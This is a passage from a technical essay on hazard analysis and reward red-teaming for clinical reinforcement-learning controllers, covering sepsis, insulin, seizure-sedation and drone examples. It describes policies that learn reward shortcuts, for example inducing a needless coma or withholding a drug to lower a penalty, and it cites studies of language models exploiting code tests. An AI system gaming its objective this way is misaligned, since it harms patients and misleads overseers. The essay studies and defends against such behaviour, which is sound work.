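The penalty is also easy to avoid in these scenarios. In scenario A, any dose of vasopressor is enough, even one too small to raise a pressure of 50 to a safe level. In B and D, lowering the dose one level from the highest is enough. The retrained policy did recommend more low-dose vasopressors. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting low blood pressure that doctors had left untreated. They may be right, but the counts cannot rule out that the policy had learned to give the smallest dose that avoids the penalty.

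### Why 99.5 and 90 are not comparable

Festor and colleagues report a median estimated value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained policy and 0 for the clinicians. They conclude that the retraining made the policy safer without substantially reducing its performance. But the first two numbers measure different things. The original policy's value counts only survival. The retrained policy's value also includes the penalties:

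$$V_{\text{new}}(\pi)=V_{\text{survival}}(\pi)-30\,N(\pi)$$

where $N(\pi)$ is the average number of unsafe decisions per patient, discounted in the same way as the rewards.

The fall of 9.5 points could come entirely from penalties. If the retrained policy makes 0.32 unsafe decisions per patient, the penalties subtract 9.5 points and its value for survival is still 99.5. If it makes 0.1, the penalties subtract 3 points and its value for survival has fallen to 93. Festor and colleagues note that a harsher reward should lower the value, but they do not report the retrained policy's value for survival, which they would need to support their conclusion. Jia and colleagues' returns of 10.9 and 8.07 do not have this problem, because they put their penalty in the cost function and left the reward unchanged.

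The values are hard to believe. If the AI Clinician's original ±100 scale still applied, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody dies, and the clinicians' value of 0 would mean that about half of their patients die. But 90-day mortality in the AI Clinician's training records was 18.9%.

### Rules that doctors break half the time

Clinicians made the supposedly unsafe choice in more than half of the cases in scenarios A and C. Either intensive-care doctors often leave dangerously low blood pressure untreated, or the scenarios include many patients for whom waiting was reasonable. Scenario B is a more convincing example of an error, because doctors did what it describes only 2.5% of the time.

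Festor and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation when they trained models to predict when clinicians would make an unsafe decision. In scenario A, the untreated patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, and they were less likely to be sedated. Doctors may have accepted low blood pressure in patients who otherwise looked fairly well. Some of the patients were probably dying and doctors had stopped trying to raise their blood pressure, although the researchers had tried to exclude such cases. Doctors also make deliberate exceptions in scenario B, such as after bleeding around the brain, when they sometimes use vasopressors to keep blood pressure unusually high so that blood can pass through narrowed arteries.

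Scenario A accounts for about 70% of the clinicians' unsafe decisions, so doubts about its definition affect most of the 12% reduction. Recommending treatment for a patient whose doctors had good reason to wait would count as an improvement in safety.

The penalty can also mislead the policy during training. Suppose doctors deliberately keep a patient's blood pressure high with the maximum vasopressor dose for seven steps, and the patient survives. Without discounting, this history scores 100 − 7 × 30 = −110 on the ±100 scale. A history in which the patient dies without any flagged decision scores −100, so the successful treatment ranks below the death.

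The hazard in the STPA of the seizure controller was deep sedation "without a current indication", and neurologists had to define what counted as an indication. Festor and colleagues' scenarios have no equivalent phrase, partly because the database seldom records why a doctor chose to wait. Intensive-care doctors could use the clinical notes to review a sample of the 15,630 decisions in scenario A and estimate how many were mistakes. If most were not mistakes, the scenario would need a narrower definition before anyone used it to penalise a policy.

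### The harmful output and its cause

In both projects, the analysis was most useful where it identified a harmful output that someone could count, because a policy could then pass or fail a test for it. The hazard "the dose changes suddenly" led to a test on old records, which put no patient at risk and exposed a serious fault. Festor and colleagues' scenarios led to a similar test, on which the original policy did slightly better than the doctors.

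Neither analysis was as specific about causes. "Reward function is coarse" and "no hard-coded rules" do not indicate which dangerous behaviour a policy will learn. The York team could have written something more precise before training, such as "the reward is the same whether the dose reaches its maximum in one step or in four". Anyone could have checked that statement against the reward formula, and it implies that the objective does not discourage a jump in dose. The researchers could get the 35% figure only by running the finished policy, because it depended on the records and the training.

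It was unclear why the original policy jumped between doses, so the choice of repair was partly guesswork. The reward may have left out the harm from these jumps, which would call for a different objective. The inputs may not have shown how the dose was changing, which would call for a new input. Or a few lucky survivors may have made the top dose look too good, which would call for better evidence about high doses. Retraining the policy with each of the two changes separately would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

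Checking a policy against a list of named outputs also misses any hazard that isn't on the list. Each of Festor and colleagues' four scenarios covers a single decision, so a policy that raised the vasopressor dose from 0 to 0.786 in a patient with a MAP of 70 would pass all four but fail Jia and colleagues' test.

Yan and Shen (2025) build the limits into training differently. Their sepsis policy has to satisfy a separate constraint based on physiological safety boundaries, which is meant to protect patients even where the records contain unsafe treatment. They estimate 78% lower mortality than under clinicians' decisions, but this figure is retrospective and needs the same caution as the AI Clinician's. With a separate constraint, nobody has to decide how to weigh an unsafe dose against survival, but clinicians still have to say which doses are unsafe and for whom. In the University of York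 article, Festor and Komorowski likewise write that their own method could work for any reinforcement-learning system as long as researchers can define the undesirable behaviour.

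## Versions of STPA made for learned policies

The York researchers could count the sudden changes in their sepsis policy's doses, but they could not tell why training had produced them. Analysts have the same problem in STPA's last step, when they look for such causes, because a trained neural network consists of thousands or millions of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "sedate if seizures continue".

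An analyst can avoid the problem by leaving the network out of the analysis. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies STPA to the way clinicians work with diagnostic software. The hazards it identifies include clinicians who rely on the software too much, clinicians who distrust it, and unclear or inconsistent explanations. Listing these hazards would not reveal what the network had learned. Other researchers have extended STPA to the training process or replaced part of the analysis with experiments on the finished policy.

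### Training stages and network layers

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two included development in the control structure, and all 31 treated a learned model as a single block. Most of the papers concerned vehicles, ships or robots. The one healthcare paper tried a version of STPA for privacy.

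DeepSTPA, which Qi and colleagues propose, adds control loops for each stage of development: data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. In reinforcement learning, data preparation consists of building the simulated scenarios and writing the reward. Analysts also examine how each layer of the network could contribute to a wrong output. Qi and colleagues demonstrated the method on a car's automatic emergency brake controlled by reinforcement learning. The last column below adds invented equivalents for the seizure controller.

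| Where it arises | Unsafe action in the braking study | Equivalent in the seizure controller |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the environment | Developers design an incomplete reward function | The reward counts only seizures |
| Training | Developers choose wrong hyperparameters (settings that govern training) | A low discount factor makes late harm count for almost nothing |
| Operation | The component does not send the correct signal | The controller sets the wrong dose |
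| A layer that extracts features | The layer samples its input too coarsely | The EEG detector misses a short seizure |
| The network's output | The highest estimated value differs from the true one | A rarely used dose looks better than it is |

The first row covers the sedation shortcut. Qi and colleagues explain that developers may forget a secondary goal. This explanation is more useful than "the control algorithm is flawed" because it identifies who made the error and at what stage, but it does not identify the forgotten goal. A team would still have to check the reward against each hazard on a list to notice that nothing in the reward discourages a coma.

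Qi and colleagues argue that the original STPA cannot find such errors unless someone models the development stages. This is true when the diagram shows only operation, but Leveson and Thomas's handbook already allows a control structure for development. DeepSTPA's practical contribution is a standard diagram that includes the development stages, so analysts are less likely to leave them out.

The analysis of layers is less useful for finding shortcuts. Shortcuts score well, whereas a badly designed layer usually lowers a policy's score. Every layer of the seizure controller could work as intended while the policy chose to put the patient in a coma. The last row is an exception, because it describes the inflated estimates that probably affected several sepsis and ventilation policies, but the paper's remedies for it don't transfer well to medicine. One is to let the policy occasionally try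 random actions, which nobody can do with patients. Another is to add rewards for intermediate progress. DeepVent did that with a severity score, and its formula rewarded improvements that did not last.

Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" in identifying hazards and causes and STPA as "partial", and they report that DeepSTPA takes more time and effort. They graded both methods themselves and took the STPA results from an earlier paper on emergency braking. A fairer test would be to give the same learned controller to separate teams and compare their lists of hazards and causes with the faults that developers later found.

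### An insulin controller and its developers

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) presents PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). PHASE draws the system's boundaries around the processes of developing and using the model, because developers control the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns. It does not look inside the network. It also allows a component's place in the control structure to change. For example, a sepsis alert for premature babies gives doctors feedback if they are free to ignore it, but controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. The same would apply to a seizure controller that only recommends doses.

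One of the paper's three case studies is a reinforcement learning program that researchers in Canada are developing for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood glucose and injects insulin automatically. In 2023 the lead analyst worked through the case with two reinforcement learning researchers, one of whom develops such programs. Their three analyses covered the device, the design of the program and its use in patient care.

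They defined two hazards for the device: a dose larger than the patient needs and a dose that is too small. From four control actions they derived 17 unsafe control actions and seven loss scenarios. Most of the scenarios involve equipment, such as a faulty glucose sensor or a damaged tube, but one is "improper design of the reward function". The diagram also shows that the patient cannot give feedback directly to the program or the pump.

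The second analysis treats the developer as the controller. The developer's control actions include specifying the reward, building the training environment, choosing the inputs and deciding when to evaluate the model. Here the team described the reward's possible fault more precisely, as favouring short-term drops in glucose at the expense of the patient's long-term health. That is a shortcut by omission, and the description is specific enough to check against a formula. Rismani and colleagues don't give one, but suppose the reward at each step were the fall in glucose:

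$$r_t=g_t-g_{t+1}$$

Without discounting, the intermediate readings cancel and the total reward is $g_0-g_T$, the first reading minus the last. Lowering a patient's glucose from 12 to 6 mmol/L would earn 6 points, but lowering it to 3 mmol/L, which is dangerously low, would earn 9. A developer could find this fault on paper and correct it by rewarding time within a safe range.

The long-term harm is harder to detect. The goal in the second analysis is to perform well with simulated clinical data, and its two hazards are wrong doses in the simulation. Diabetes can damage the eyes and kidneys over many years, so if the simulator covers only days or weeks, a policy could neglect long-term health and still pass every test in it.

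The third analysis covers caregivers, who may fail to intervene when the device malfunctions, and physicians, who may prescribe it to unsuitable patients or avoid it when it would help. PHASE also adds a type of loss scenario in which a system changes faster than its safeguards, for example through retraining. A hospital would risk this if it updated its EEG detector without repeating the seizure controller's tests.

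The insulin case shows that widening the boundary can make a vague entry specific. It does not show that PHASE finds faults that specialists would otherwise miss, because the specialists took part and may already have known about the danger. The team also did not test a trained policy against the list. The time required appears modest. In another of the case studies, on image-generating software, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst and suggest having several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists.

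### Flying a drone past a tree

RL-STPA searches for causes in the trained policy instead of the diagram. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL-STPA* that applying STPA directly would mean considering every action in every possible state, which quickly becomes impractical when states and actions vary continuously. Their method divides a task into phases and tests the policy in each phase separately. Engineers then add sensor noise, delay commands or change the surroundings, and look for the conditions in which unsafe actions occur. They use the results to change the reward or the training, then repeat the process. STPA-RL, a similarly named method from 2024, instead uses reinforcement learning to help explore loss scenarios.

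The researchers tried RL-STPA on a simulated four-rotor delivery drone. It had to fly through a forest, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver its package within half a metre of the target. They trained one policy for the whole mission over 20 million time steps. They then divided the mission into three phases (takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing) and reported results for obstacle avoidance. In each run, the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a point on the other side. They did 20 runs in each condition.

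| Wind speed (m/s) | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees close together and no wind, the success rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak in the three-tree test, and sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong in the 9 m/s wind. They acknowledge that the method finds correlations between conditions and failures, and that the causes inside the network remain largely unknown.

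The most important result comes from the easiest test. With one tree and no wind, all 20 runs succeeded, yet the drone violated the minimum separation. The success rate counted whether the drone got past the tree, so it hid the breach. To measure this separately, the researchers scored the phase with a penalty that they had written for it:

$$\text{penalty}=-5\times\frac{d_{\text{limit}}-d}{d_{\text{limit}}}$$

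Here $d$ is the drone's distance from the tree and $d_{\text{limit}}$ is the minimum separation. At half the permitted distance the penalty is −2.5. (As printed, the formula would give a bonus for flying further away than the limit, so presumably it applies only to distances below it.)

Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of unchanging size and wind up to 4.5 m/s. This contradicts their own analysis. They list a breach of minimum separation as a hazard, and the breach occurred in still air. One run in 20 at 4.5 m/s also failed. Even 20 successes in 20 runs are weak evidence of safety, since the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 14%.

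The researchers responded by adding training stages with increasing wind, each lasting 3 million steps, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They gave no results from the retrained policy, citing a lack of space, so the study doesn't show whether the repairs worked.

### Shortcut or lack of robustness

The failures in wind look like a lack of robustness, meaning that the policy performs badly in conditions its training did not prepare it for. The researchers concluded that training had included too little disturbance. Hitting a tree does not further the drone's own objective. The policy may not have caused some of the failures, because a wind of 18 m/s is faster than the drone's speed limit of 15 m/s. If that limit applies to its speed through the air, no policy could hold the drone in position against such a wind.

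The breach in still air could be a shortcut. Flying close to the tree shortens the route, and a reward that gives much more weight to arrival than to distance from obstacles would favour it. The researchers strengthened the penalty, which suggests they suspected this. But the reward may already have favoured a wider path, and the policy may have flown too close because its training was incomplete.

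Engineers could distinguish between the two explanations by calculating the training reward for a close path and a wide path. If the close path scores higher, the reward is at fault, and more training would only make the breach more consistent. If the wide path scores higher, the policy has failed to learn the behavior that the reward favors. The calculation needs no further flights, but engineers must have already noticed the close path. A search that targets the reward itself, by contrast, can begin before there is a policy to test.

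### Testing the seizure controller in phases

RL-STPA could expose the sedation shortcut if the team chose the right measure of harm. Nobody could deliberately disturb the treatment of real patients, so the tests would need a simulator that models seizures, blood pressure and both drugs. It would also have to keep the patient's true seizures separate from the detector's reports. The team might divide treatment into four phases.

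| Phase | The patient at the start | What the team varies | Harm to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Convulsive status continues after two suitable drugs | Pump delay, response to the sedative | True seizure time beyond the agreed limit |
| Maintenance | The antiseizure drug leaves 4 seizure-minutes an hour, which the neurologists accept | Electrode noise, detector sensitivity | Hours of deep sedation without an indication |
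| Withdrawal | Deeply sedated, but the indication has ended | How fast the body clears the sedative, a vasopressor given by a nurse | Further hours of deep sedation |
| Recovery | Awake on the antiseizure drug | A brief return of mild seizures | A new coma without an indication |

In a 48-hour maintenance run, a policy that had learned the shortcut might deepen the sedation after six hours and keep it there. The detector would report 4 seizure-minutes an hour at first and 0 for the remaining 42 hours. If the team defined success as fewer than 5 reported seizure-minutes an hour, the policy would pass throughout, but the measure in the table would record 42 hours of unjustified coma. As with the drone in still air, the team could see the harm without disturbing anything, as long as it measured something other than the controller's success.

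The emergency phase tests for the opposite error, sedating too little. A policy that never sedated anyone deeply would do perfectly in the other three phases but would leave patients in refractory status without the treatment they need.

Disturbances would help identify the kind of fault. If the policy chooses a coma in the maintenance phase only when electrode noise raises the count from 4 to 12, it lacks robustness, because the noise makes this patient look sicker. If it chooses a coma when the signal is clean, and the coma earns the higher reward, it has learned the shortcut.

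To test whether the blinded sensor is to blame, the team would have to retrain the policy with the true seizure count in place of the detector's. Suppose deep sedation leaves 5 seizure-minutes an hour and the detector misses all of them. Changing the input to the finished policy would not be enough, because when given a 5 instead of a 0, it may give more sedative, as it has learned to do for seizures. In retraining, the coma would score −5 an hour and the antiseizure drug −4, so a policy that had relied on undetected seizures should switch to the drug. If the retrained policy still induced the coma, the fault would lie in the harm that the reward omits.

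In the withdrawal phase, the policy would lack the feedback that the STPA had found missing. It could not distinguish a recovered patient from one on the same doses whose seizures would return under lighter sedation, so at least one of them would get the wrong treatment.

These tests depend heavily on the simulator. If its EEG stays readable however deep the sedation, the blinded sensor cannot appear in any run, so someone has to suspect that problem before building the simulator. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, a team would also need about 300 runs without a failure in each condition, instead of the drone study's 20.

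### Language models as drafters

Someone still has to think of the harms that such tests will measure, and a language model can draft a long list of them. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to guide a modified STPA of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They asked the model for people whom the chatbot might affect, then for what each of them valued and could lose, and then for hazards that could lead to each loss. They identified 20 groups of people, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. With human supervision, the model then merged the hazards into 50. It also suggested 10 to 15 ways to control each hazard, and the researchers selected and combined the useful ones.

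Some of the suggestions were good. The researchers say they would not have anticipated the hazard that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. But another of the 50 hazards, that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", is a missing solution rather than a dangerous state. Merging hazards is also risky, because a clinical team could merge "deep sedation without a current indication" into "inappropriate treatment" and lose the detail that makes the entry testable.

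Hong and colleagues offer the chatbot as an illustration and do not compare the model's list with one written by experts. They warn that developers may rely on the model too much, and that people without safety training may produce a more superficial analysis. The radiotherapy FMEA by Nair and colleagues provides better evidence of quality because experts reviewed every suggestion, rejecting 23% as meaningless or irrelevant. Half of the failure modes they kept were software errors, but the three with the highest scores concerned confusion over which staff member was responsible for a check.

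*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) examines faults in the drafting tools, which may cite safety standards that do not exist, write constraints too vague to test, or keep no record of which prompt produced which result. The paper presents a tool that addresses some of these faults. For every command of every controller, the tool creates a slot for each of STPA's four types of unsafe control action, and the language model must either fill the slot or explain why that type does not apply. In tests with models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

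The choice of model made a large difference. When the researchers had the tool analyse its own design, a strong pair of models recovered 18 of the 21 principles meant to govern its analysis and all eight that govern its records and checks. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. A program counted these by looking for matching words in the text, so the figures show that a topic came up but not that the analysis of it was sound. The paper also reports that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under controlled settings, so a hospital would be unwise to trust the result of a single run.

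A language model could fill every slot and still describe the context too loosely, as engineers working without a neurologist might. It could then miss a patient for whom four minutes of seizures an hour is acceptable.

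## Red-teaming the objective before deployment

Objective red-teaming starts from the reward and searches for hazards that the objective rewards, which a list of hazards alone does not identify. Part of this search requires only the reward formula.

### Six steps

1. Write down the objective exactly as the training program calculates it, including what happens when a record ends.
2. Ask clinicians how a controller could earn the highest score with a badly treated patient.
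3. Train several policies in a simulator to score as highly as possible on the objective.
4. Score those policies on harms that the objective leaves out.
5. Have clinicians inspect the cases where the policies differ most from ordinary care, or where the two scores disagree most.
6. Revise the objective or the controller's authority, then repeat the search.

Some of this is established practice. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts one diabetes simulator, UVA/Padova, in place of animal studies before researchers test an insulin controller on people. Reinforcement learning researchers commonly train a policy, watch what it does and edit the reward by hand. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) suspect that this process is slow and ad hoc. Clinician review of surprising recommendations is a published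 method. The second step is not established practice in medicine. The sequence as a whole is a proposal that combines separate studies, and its effect on patient harm is unknown.

### Reading the formula

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, trained policies to give insulin to simulated people with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes the reward was minus a risk score, which the paper prints as

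$$\text{risk}(b)=10\left(c_0\ln(b)^{c_1}-c_2\right)^2$$

where $b$ is blood glucose in mg/dL, $c_0=3.35506$, $c_1=0.8353$ and $c_2=3.7932$. As printed, the risk is lowest at a glucose of about 3 mg/dL, which would kill the patient. The paper also states that the risk is 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL. The formula gives that result only if $c_0$ is 3.5506 and multiplies the whole difference, and the lowest risk is then at about 139 mg/dL. The program presumably used the correct version, because the trained policies greatly reduced low blood glucose. But a team that worked from the printed formula would be attacking the wrong objective, which is why the first step specifies the code.

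The correct version also has a shortcut, which Fox and colleagues found themselves. The reward is never positive, and a simulated episode ended if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL, so a policy could stop the deductions by driving glucose to a lethal level. They therefore subtracted 100,000 points for such an ending. Anyone can check by hand that this penalty is large enough. With their discount factor of 0.99, future deductions total at most 100 times the largest single deduction, which is about 400. Continuing therefore loses at most about 40,000 points, which is less than the penalty for a lethal ending.

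When Fox and colleagues adapted trained policies to new patients, they dropped the penalty, which they considered unnecessary after the initial training, and added 100 points to every reward. This makes the reward positive between about 36 and 573 mg/dL, but it is still negative outside that range, where ending an episode early could again raise the total reward. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also concerns diabetes, makes the penalty grow with the number of steps remaining. The same approach would suit the seizure controller, because the FMEA found that death could score higher than survival with continuing seizures. The controller can lose at most 60 points an hour, so deducting more than 60 points for every hour remaining at death would remove that advantage.

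Clinicians can find other shortcuts if the team explains the score in ordinary terms. "How could a patient have no reported seizures all night and still be badly treated?" is easier to answer than a question about reward functions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives examples of flawed rewards that would help the team write such questions. One traffic reward uses speed in place of commuting time, and a pandemic reward omits the political downsides of restrictions. The team could ask clinicians which measurements in the score stand in for something else and which downsides of treatment the score omits.

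### Training against the objective

A policy in training can find combinations of actions that nobody on the red team suggested. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) used a diabetes simulator as one of four settings for studying deliberately flawed rewards. In the version that *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes, the reward prioritizes lowering the monetary cost of insulin, while the researchers judge the policy by the patient's health risk. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that a policy trained on such a reward sacrifices the patient's health to keep costs low. These experiments follow the third and fourth steps, but the researchers had a large advantage over a real red team because they planted the flaw and already knew which harm to measure.

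Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also automated the repair. Their program trains a policy on the flawed reward, then pairs its simulated histories with those of a reference policy and asks which history in each pair is better. From the answers it learns a correction $g$, and the next policy trains on

$$r_{\text{new}}(s,a,s')=r_{\text{flawed}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

The method favours lowering the reward for bad behaviour over raising it for good behaviour. In the diabetes simulator, the repaired reward produced better policies than the reference policy, which had imitated a few expert demonstrations. However, a program supplied the preferences by consulting the true reward, and doctors comparing two long insulin records would make other kinds of mistakes. When the researchers trained on the repaired diabetes reward for longer than they had during the repair, the patients' results eventually got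 worse. A red team should therefore train its test policies for longer than the developers plan to train the final controller.

It should also keep policies from intermediate stages of training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses training methods that adjust a policy directly by small steps, and shows that training can stall near a bad behaviour whose score lies between the starting policy's average and the best available. Suppose an untreated patient scores −20 an hour, needless light sedation −8 and the antiseizure drug −4. The drug is the best choice, but a policy might stall at light sedation, and developers who stopped training at that point would release a policy that sedates patients needlessly.

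Evidence on how thorough a search must be comes mostly from computer programming, where language models earn reward for code that passes a set of tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write faulty repairs that would still pass the tests, then ran each one alongside the correct repair. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing repair that behaved differently from the correct one in 22.4% of 49 tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in an average of 57.8% of tasks over three runs. Each run succeeded on 28 or 29 tasks, and the three together on 35. Some differences were minor, since only 21.8% of tasks had one that appeared on a case the task described. Even so, a single failed search is weak evidence that a reward is sound, and a clinical team would want to use several training algorithms and many random starts.

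Rajan's attackers also raised false alarms. When he did not show Claude Sonnet 5.5 the correct repair, 31% of the passing "exploits" it proposed were the correct repair. A clinical search will also raise false alarms, for example by flagging a medically induced coma in a patient with refractory status epilepticus, for whom it can be the right treatment, so a neurologist has to judge each find. Attempts to fix the tests did worse, with 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote rejecting the correct repair. A second model, used as a judge, rated seven flawed tasks as fixed, but running the code confirmed only one. The corresponding check for a clinical objective is to train new policies against the revised reward and confirm that the treatment patients need still scores best.

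### Three rounds on the seizure controller

The team can use the simulator proposed for the RL-STPA tests and count the same harms, plus hours of low blood pressure. The run below and the controller are both hypothetical.

In the first round, the reward is the negative of the reported seizure-minutes, and every policy that trains for long enough learns to keep the patient in permanent deep sedation, as in the opening example.

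For the second round, the team adopts the repair from the FMEA. The penalty for deep sedation is now 8 points an hour if staff have recorded an indication for it and 15 if they have not. One patient has non-convulsive seizures, which the drug reduces from 20 minutes an hour to 12, and should not be deeply sedated. The designers expect the controller to choose the drug, at −12 an hour, over unindicated deep sedation, at −15, but the search finds an option that scores higher than both.

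| Treatment of the non-convulsive patient | First 6 hours | Next 42 hours | Discounted return ($\gamma$ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coma without an indication | −15 an hour | −15 an hour | −574 |
| Antiseizure drug throughout | −12 an hour | −12 an hour | −459 |
| Drug withheld, then coma | −20 an hour | −8 an hour | −376 |

In the last row the controller withholds the antiseizure drug. Seizures continue for 20 minutes an hour, the staff conclude that the drug has failed, and after six hours they record an indication for deep sedation. The penalty for the coma is then only 8 points an hour. The controller has learned to associate a low dose of the antiseizure drug with a smaller penalty for sedation, without any concept of deceiving anyone.

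In the third round, an indication counts only if a blood test has shown an effective level of the antiseizure drug for an agreed time. Withholding the drug no longer reduces the penalty for the coma, so the drug alone becomes the best choice for this patient. For a patient in refractory convulsive status whom the drug also leaves at 12, the coma remains the best choice because the coma scores −8. The team would then look for flaws in the blood test, for example by asking what happens if a nurse draws the sample from the line that carries the drug.

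For the second round to find anything, the simulator had to model the staff as well as the patient's body, because the staff watch the seizure count and change what they record.

Averages can hide a bad revision. Suppose a change spares 95 patients one hour of needless sedation each but leaves five patients in refractory status without treatment for 15 hours each. The total hours of bad treatment fall by 20, but the revision is still unacceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) lists this pattern, a better average with worse results in rare high-consequence cases, among the failures that its simulated clinics can expose. The team should therefore report results separately for each kind of patient.

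Xu and colleagues leave mortality out of their reward and use mortality to judge whether the reward produces good policies, so that the training score and the test differ. But if a team keeps revising its reward until the policies do well on the same list of harms, that list becomes part of the objective. Keeping a few harms back until the last round would give a more independent test.

### Trajectory inspection

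*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) is a worked example of the fifth step in sepsis. The team rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code, using 20,090 intensive-care admissions. The rebuilt model could simulate a patient's predicted course under its own recommendations. The team, which included a physician, compared these simulations with the patients' real histories and with their clinical notes, which were not part of the policy's data.

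Two rules selected the cases. The first selected states in which the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than usual and doctors had chosen that treatment at most 1% of the time. The second selected patients for whom the model predicted a far better outcome than they actually had.

The first rule identified a woman who was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. For patients in her state, doctors most often gave 30 mL of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor, although her doctors were by then removing fluid. Only six patients in the training data had received the recommended treatment in that state. All six survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the usual treatment. At the usual treatment's survival rate, all six would survive about 60% of the time, so the data gave almost no reason to prefer the aggressive treatment.

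The second rule selected a man with advanced lung cancer who died of respiratory failure after he, his family and his doctors had agreed to stop aggressive treatment. In all five simulated histories, he was alive at 90 days. The policy had proposed using fluids and vasopressors sparingly, which could not have cured the cancer. The model's inputs did not include the cancer, although it was recorded in his notes.

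Ji and colleagues then checked whether these oddities were general. In the 100 states where the policy's recommended treatment had the least support in the data, doctors had given that treatment about six times per state on average. Usual care in 99 of those states involved no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87. The model also predicted that patients would leave intensive care implausibly early. Of the simulated stays that patients survived, 52.8% ended with the patient still on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% of the real ones. This was partly because the data preparation cut every record off after 20 four-hour windows and treated the cut as the end of the stay. The model therefore learned that a very sick patient's stay might end at any moment.

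The AI Clinician's designers defended their model by showing that simulated and real histories had almost the same average length, but Ji and colleagues found that the lengths had quite different distributions.

Their study reviewed only two patients in depth, and its first rule looks for too much treatment. Catching a seizure policy that left refractory status untreated would require a matching rule for too little. Most of the faults they found came from the records and from small samples. But a shortcut that really earns its reward should also attract attention. The seizure controller would predict zero seizures where real care left four, and a neurologist reading the simulated history would see that the patient was in a coma.

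Reviewers may benefit from seeing the policy's treatment beside ordinary care. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) gave language models 517 records of programs at work, some of which had cheated on their tests. GPT-5.2, the best performer, detected 63% of the cheating when it could compare records and 45% when it saw them one at a time. The models had more trouble detecting cheating that depended on the meaning of the task than cheating visible in the form of the code. Recognizing an unnecessary coma also depends on meaning, because the same doses would be correct for a different patient, so a hospital should not rely on a language model alone for the review.

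### Changing one measurement at a time

While RL-STPA changes the environment of a running policy, the Counterfactual Clinical Audit edits the patient's recorded measurements and checks whether the recommended dose moves in the direction that guidelines imply. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, a paper for the American Medical Informatics Association's 2026 symposium, applied the audit to two sepsis policies, MedDT and HCT-RL. MedDT learned to imitate doctors and received their earlier doses as input. HCT-RL was trained with a form of conservative Q-learning and did not receive those doses.

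The main test varied lactate across 15 levels, from low to extremely high, and kept the rest of the record fixed. As lactate increased, HCT-RL's treatment intensity rose steadily, by about 10%. MedDT's fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate and then partly recovered. MedDT had scored better on the usual measures, matching doctors' doses more closely and having a slightly higher estimated value (65.3 against 63.4).

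The paper describes MedDT as lowering vasopressors when lactate rises, but its measure of treatment intensity combines vasopressors with fluids, so this test cannot separate the two. Another test isolated the vasopressor. It compared MedDT's recommendations for a patient whose blood pressure alone fell with those for a sicker patient whose heart rate and lactate also rose. In records from a later database at the same Boston hospital, MedDT recommended less vasopressor for the sicker patient.

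The paper suggests that MedDT copied doctors who withdraw vasopressors from dying patients, whose lactate is often very high. This is plausible, but the records do not label comfort care, so the study could not test it directly. The audit also uses combinations of measurements that may not occur in real patients, such as extreme lactate with otherwise reassuring measurements. A third test treated sensitivity to creatinine as a fault, although creatinine reflects kidney function and a doctor might reasonably consider it when giving fluid. The paper presents the audit as a screen, and a policy that passes it would still need a prospective trial.

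The team could audit the seizure controller in a similar way without a simulator. They would hold the reported seizure count at zero and lengthen the recorded period of deep sedation from 12 hours to 72. Guidelines recommend 24 to 48 hours for refractory cases, so a sound policy should begin to lower the dose in that range. If the dose stays flat, the policy may have learned the shortcut or may lack an input for how long the patient has been unconscious, and either fault needs correcting.

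### An evaluation that shares the fault

In *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* and the fuller *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) studied the effects of sorting irregular hospital records into equal time windows before training. Of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, 43 used data prepared this way.

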